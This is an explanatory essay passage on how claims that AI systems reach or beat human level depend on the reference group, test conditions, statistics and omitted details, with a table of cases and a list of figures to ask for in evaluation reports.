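The measured effect of AI can depend heavily on which output is counted. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied how AI affected programmers' work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that it raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. A reader could therefore conclude that AI more than doubled the pace of software development, raised it by 30% or made no clear difference, depending on whether they counted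 activity, releases or downloads.

These numbers can easily fit together. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, while deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the other 64%. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the time per release falls to

> 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, which allows 1.3 times as many releases. Even if the coding took no time at all, there would be only about 1.6 times as many. AI research also has steps that faster coding doesn't shorten, such as waiting for a large experiment to finish, so a laboratory could produce several times as much code without coming near Anthropic's threshold.

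Anthropic avoids part of this problem by explaining the threshold in terms of effective compute, which doesn't depend on how busy the researchers were. Attributing the growth to AI is harder. Take again the case in which compute and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, so that double the pace means 81-fold growth in effective compute. Suppose AI doubles the pace at which methods improve but can't speed up the construction of data centres. Methods then improve 9-fold and compute threefold, for a total of 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold, AI would have to triple the pace of research on methods. But a company that bought enough chips to increase its compute 27-fold would also reach 81-fold, with no help from AI.

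Human inventions can also speed up progress. If the acceleration in Epoch's index after April 2024 was real, much of it probably came from reasoning models, which rely on a training method that human researchers developed. Anthropic would have to separate such a gain from any gain due to its own models' work, and it can't rerun the year without those models to compare.

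## What the cases share and which figures to ask for

Anthropic can't rerun a year of research without its models, so its threshold lacks a comparison. In most of the other cases, someone made a comparison, and the problem was that the claim left part of it out. The table has one row for each case except law, which has two because OpenAI cited an exam score, while DoNotPay, according to the FTC, had tested nothing.

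| Claim | Attribute measured | Reference group | Conditions | Statistic and scale | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is in the "top 10% of test takers" | Score on a simulated bar exam | Probably February candidates, many of them resitting | People had no books | Percentile (ordinal) | Which test takers |
| "Robot lawyer" | None | Lawyers | None | None | Any test |
| GPT-6 Astra "surpassed human parity" on ARC-AGI-3 | Moves needed to finish a level | Members of the public who finished it | People had 90 minutes, Astra could reason at length | Number of moves against the human median (ratio) | How an average player does on the same games |
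| "PhD-level" | Correct answers on GPQA Diamond | People with PhDs | Number of people, time and aids unstated | Share correct (ratio, for answers only) | In later versions, the tasks and the field |
| "Four times more accurate than doctors" | Correct diagnoses of published cases | 21 generalists | Each worked alone, without reference works | Ratio of two shares | Which doctors, and the ban on references |
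| "Human parity" in translation | Ratings of translated news | Professional translators | Raters saw single sentences | No significant difference in mean rating (interval at best) | A margin, and whole articles |
| "Tasks that take a person sixteen hours" | Success on software tasks | Skilled people new to the work | Automatic scoring, mostly estimated task lengths | 50% horizon in hours (ratio) | The success rate and the kind of task |
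| "Three times the compute" | Arithmetic operations | An earlier model | Precision may differ | Ratio of two counts | Which model, and which training counts |
| "Human-level", with no task | None agreed | "Humans" | None | Several rival rules | Tasks, people and a rule for combining abilities |

The system's own result usually changed little, while the human comparison changed much more. GPT-4's exam score is still roughly 298, and Microsoft's diagnostic system again got more than 80% of the journal cases right in 2026. But GPT-4 fell from the 90th percentile to slightly below the middle when Martínez compared it with people who had passed, and doctors who could look things up scored 36%, compared with 22% for those who could not. When the system's result did change a lot, the cause was usually the harness, as when Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

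### Measured, stretched or untested

An omission matters if including the missing detail would change the figure substantially. "Four times more accurate than doctors" omits that the doctors saw only 56 of the 304 cases, which hardly changes the multiple. It also omits that the doctors were barred from using reference works, which matters a good deal, because lifting the ban cut the multiple from 3.8 to 2.3 in the 2026 study. The headline therefore overstates a real measurement. Microsoft did publish the details, but in a long paper that few readers of the headline will have opened.

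"The top 10% of test takers" is also too broad, since it holds only for February candidates. "Human parity" in translation held for single sentences but not for whole articles. "Sixteen hours of work" omits the 50% success rate. Unlike that shortened version, METR's own statement reports a measurement, because it includes the success rate, the kind of task, and the range METR trusts.

ARC Prize's statement about Astra also reports a measurement. ARC Prize named the benchmark and limited the claim to action efficiency, so critics can object that people played against the clock while Astra had no time limit, and another laboratory could rerun the games without that inequality. "Three times the compute" is a measurement too, once the company names the earlier model and says what it counted. The completed claim ranks above the study of 304 medical cases because it describes only an amount of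 arithmetic, which can triple.

The claim "PhD-level" started as a measurement comparing o1 with PhD holders on GPQA. Within a year it had become "an expert in anything", which no test result could support or refute.

DoNotPay could have tested its robot lawyer but, according to the FTC, didn't. "Human-level" with no task specified is a harder case, because Chen and colleagues cite many test results for it. Those results show "human-level" ability only under some rule for combining them, and Chen and colleagues decline to set a cutoff. Their conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement based on measurements, not a measurement of human-level ability.

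### The figures to ask for

Each of these figures would have changed how people read at least one of the claims.

1. The number of tasks and how somebody chose them. Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 because ARC Prize dropped every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved.
2. Who the people were and how many took part. OpenAI compared o1 with PhD holders, but its announcement didn't give their number.
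3. The people's time, tools and pay. On one SuperGLUE task the workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and the best system beat them by almost five points.
4. The full distribution of human scores. Microsoft's 21 doctors averaged 20%, but the best of them got 41%.
5. The system's exact configuration and what it cost to run. Astra's 99.9% required a particular harness and about $340 per game.
6. The uncertainty on both sides. In the laboratory trial with novices, 4 of 77 people succeeded with language models and 5 of 76 without, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.
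7. The reliability level. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of twelve hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%.
8. Who graded, what they saw, and how often they agreed. Professional translators slightly favoured Microsoft's program on single sentences and clearly favoured the human translators on whole articles.

The sixth figure needs more than repeated runs because, as Jo and Wilson point out, a benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question.

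Readers don't need the figures about people to assess a claim that compares two AI systems. For "three times the compute", they need the fifth figure for both models, and they need to know what the company counted.

With most of these figures filled in, Microsoft's claim would read:

MAI-DxO, a Microsoft harness running OpenAI's o3 with no spending limit, correctly diagnosed 47 of 56 difficult hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, or 84% (95% interval 72% to 91%). These were the most recent cases in a larger set. Twenty-one generalist doctors from the United States and Britain, each working alone and without reference works, averaged 20% on the cases they attempted, and the best scored 41%. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case. o3 graded the answers, and physicians who rechecked 112 of them disagreed with five grades.

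That is under a hundred words. A headline writer could cut it to "AI solves 84% of hard journal cases, generalists without books 20%", which is not much longer than the original and gives both scores instead of a multiple.

The paragraph still has no interval for the doctors, but we can limit part of its width. With an average of 20%, the standard deviation across cases can't exceed 40 percentage points, so the choice of 56 cases could shift the average by at most 1.96 × 40 ÷ √56, or about 10 points either way. The choice of doctors adds to that. Such shifts change the multiple a lot because the doctors' score is in the denominator. If the true average were 15%, the system would be 5.6 times as accurate, and if it were 25%, 3.4 times.

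### How common the gaps are

Academic benchmarks often lack the same figures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists review 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If the two practices were unrelated, about one paper in twenty would follow both.

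The first percentage means that two-thirds of these benchmarks can't support any claim about human level. It isn't a failure rate, because a benchmark that only ranks models doesn't need human participants. Leaving out uncertainty estimates is harder to excuse, since comparing two models requires them too. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well after correction for chance.

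Bean and colleagues also found that about one benchmark in eight took its questions entirely from data that happened to be at hand, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that people take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

Grading is no better documented. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by language models. They looked for 20 details that another team would want to know, and expected most studies to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported 7. The number of graders appeared in 77% of papers, graders' pay in 29%, and statistical measures such as confidence intervals in 9%. Nobody had calculated in advance how many judgements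 the study needed. Of the papers that described their graders, 13% had used their own authors. Actual reporting is probably worse, because Mei and colleagues counted any mention of a detail, however vague.

The checklists that conferences give authors also have gaps. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists 22 concerns about evaluation and compares them with the checklists of two major conferences, ACL and NeurIPS. For 14 of the concerns, neither checklist has a specific item.

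*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed standard for company reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A company that follows it reports the number of questions and how it scored them, the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty, who the human test-takers were and how it recruited them, and who or what graded the answers. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the company shows it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen it.

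Under STREAM, a company should also state which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability, which would rule it out, and what would prove the company's conclusion wrong. The eight figures don't include these. A company that announces "expert level" could likewise name beforehand the score at which it would have said "not yet". However, STREAM's summary checklist has no separate item for cost or for the spread of human scores. STREAM is also a standard for reporting, as McCaslin and colleagues stress, so a company could comply by perfectly describing a bad test.

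Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed of their time. All three fell short on the same seven criteria. None included an example question, fully described how the company had prompted the model, or stated what concrete result would have overturned its conclusion. For the Virology Capabilities Test, only OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores, and only Google published margins of error.

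Scores on the same test also depend on an apparently minor detail, the answer format. When OpenAI let the models pick one answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 tied at 59%. When the test's developers required every correct answer to a question, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, which showed that o3 had improved. Reed and colleagues then added the missing human scores to Google's chart, which put Gemini ahead of experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. But according to a note under the chart, the experts had taken the virology test in the harder format and Gemini in the easier one. Anyone who adds a human baseline afterwards has to use existing human data, which may come from a different test.

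### A common scale for people and machines

Even complete figures don't let a reader compare one benchmark with another. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts human and AI scores for several tests, including diagnosis, GPQA and household robots, on one chart from 0 to 100. For two of the tests, it sets the human score at 100% because people do such tasks routinely. It warns in a note that scores on different rows aren't comparable. Some researchers have tried to build a scale that would make them comparable.

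*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a system that rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. Language models rate the questions using written rubrics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way.

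A system's ability on a demand is the level of that demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester repeated the hardest questions many times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. The profile can also explain failures. A system with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, whatever its other strengths.

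Zhou and colleagues checked the language model ratings in two ways. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on. The ratings also predicted which questions a model would answer correctly, and were better at this than the rival methods on unfamiliar benchmarks. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

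Prediction of what models will do doesn't yet place them among people. The original rule of thumb was that each level makes success ten times rarer in the world's population. Romero and colleagues try to replace it with a calculation:

> L = −log(p) ÷ log(B)

Here L is the level, p the share of the world's people who would answer correctly, and B how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, level 3 means one person in a thousand succeeds. Romero and colleagues estimated B separately for each demand and found that one more level makes success about 17 times rarer for attention, 5 times for knowledge and 1.3 times for spatial reasoning. If these estimates are right, "level 4" means quite different things for different demands until someone corrects the scale.

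Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so p comes from language models. The prompt contains a question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. In one example, 19% of 15-year-olds in an international school test correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his stride. The model then estimates what share of all living people would succeed.

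Romero and colleagues tested this step on cases where they knew the answer. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or pupils in one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. An obvious alternative to asking a model is to use the subgroup's rate unchanged.

| Test | Subgroup's rate, unchanged | Language models' estimates |
|---|---|---|
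| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | Error 6.8 points, correlation 0.95 | Error 3.0 to 4.3 points, correlation 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | Error 12.9 points, correlation 0.83 | Error 12.1 to 16.4 points, correlation 0.53 to 0.71 |

The language models helped on the reasoning puzzles. On the school test, all five ordered the questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted number did, although the two columns average the results somewhat differently. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method responds to cultural distance, and they expect better models to close the gap. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so the method fails for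 the countries that matter most to an estimate for the whole world.

The five language models also gave different estimates for the world's population, and there are no observed results to show which is closest. For the school test, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the pupils' actual success rates by 9 percentage points on average, and the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45.

Even the accuracy on reasoning puzzles isn't enough to show that a language model can tell the upper levels apart. With B at 10, levels 2, 3 and 4 stand for success rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. These rates are within one percentage point of each other, while the average error is three points. The world's population also includes babies and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, so outperforming 99% of it is easier than it sounds.

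ADeLe is therefore useful for predicting where a system will fail, but a figure such as "one person in a thousand could do this" is so far only an estimate generated by a language model. Burnell and colleagues propose the slower method of testing a large, representative sample of adults. Until someone does that, a claim about the group tested, such as 15-year-olds in 57 countries, is safer than one about humanity.

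### When a loose comparison is enough

All this may seem too much to ask of a casual remark, since people can rank things well without units. A head chef can usually say after a few evenings which of two cooks is better, and geologists rank minerals by hardness by seeing which scratches which. Users could easily tell GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though METR's error margins for the two still overlapped. Loose claims can also correct a badly outdated belief. "PhD-level" was useful news to anyone who still thought chatbots failed at school mathematics.

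Such rankings are reliable when the gap is large or when one system wins at everything that matters, because then any weighting of the tasks gives the same order. They are less reliable when the candidates are close. In GDPval, experienced professionals comparing the same pieces of work agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

A second serious objection is that companies will chase whatever numbers people demand, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company can train its models on material similar to a popular test, and McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. But the drivers and regulators Volkswagen deceived would not have been better off with the phrase "clean diesel" and no test. Most of the eight figures also describe the comparison rather than the system's score, such as how many doctors took part and whether they had books,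 and training a model harder doesn't change them.

Disclosure can become a formality, though. Mei and colleagues note that authors fill in conference checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. Disclosure also takes time, which small teams may not have. So it makes sense to ask for the full list only when something important depends on the answer.

A ranking is enough for someone choosing between two systems at the same price, if the work is easy to check and the choice is easy to reverse. If the better system costs more, the buyer needs to know how much better it is. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients a year, each wrong diagnosis costs $5,000 on average, and a diagnostic tool costs $200,000 a year. The tool pays for itself only if it prevents at least 40 wrong diagnoses a year, raising accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. "More accurate than our doctors" would be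 true whether the tool added 0.1 points and saved $50,000 or added 2 points and saved $1 million.

If the clinic wants the tool to act without a doctor, it also needs the actual error rate, including false alarms among healthy patients, and some idea of how bad the worst errors are. Burnell and colleagues say that even their profile of a system's faculties can't replace testing the whole system on the work it will do. They add that a system's speed matters as well as its capabilities, and so do its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. The clinic therefore needs a trial with its own patients and staff, in which the doctors can still overrule the tool.
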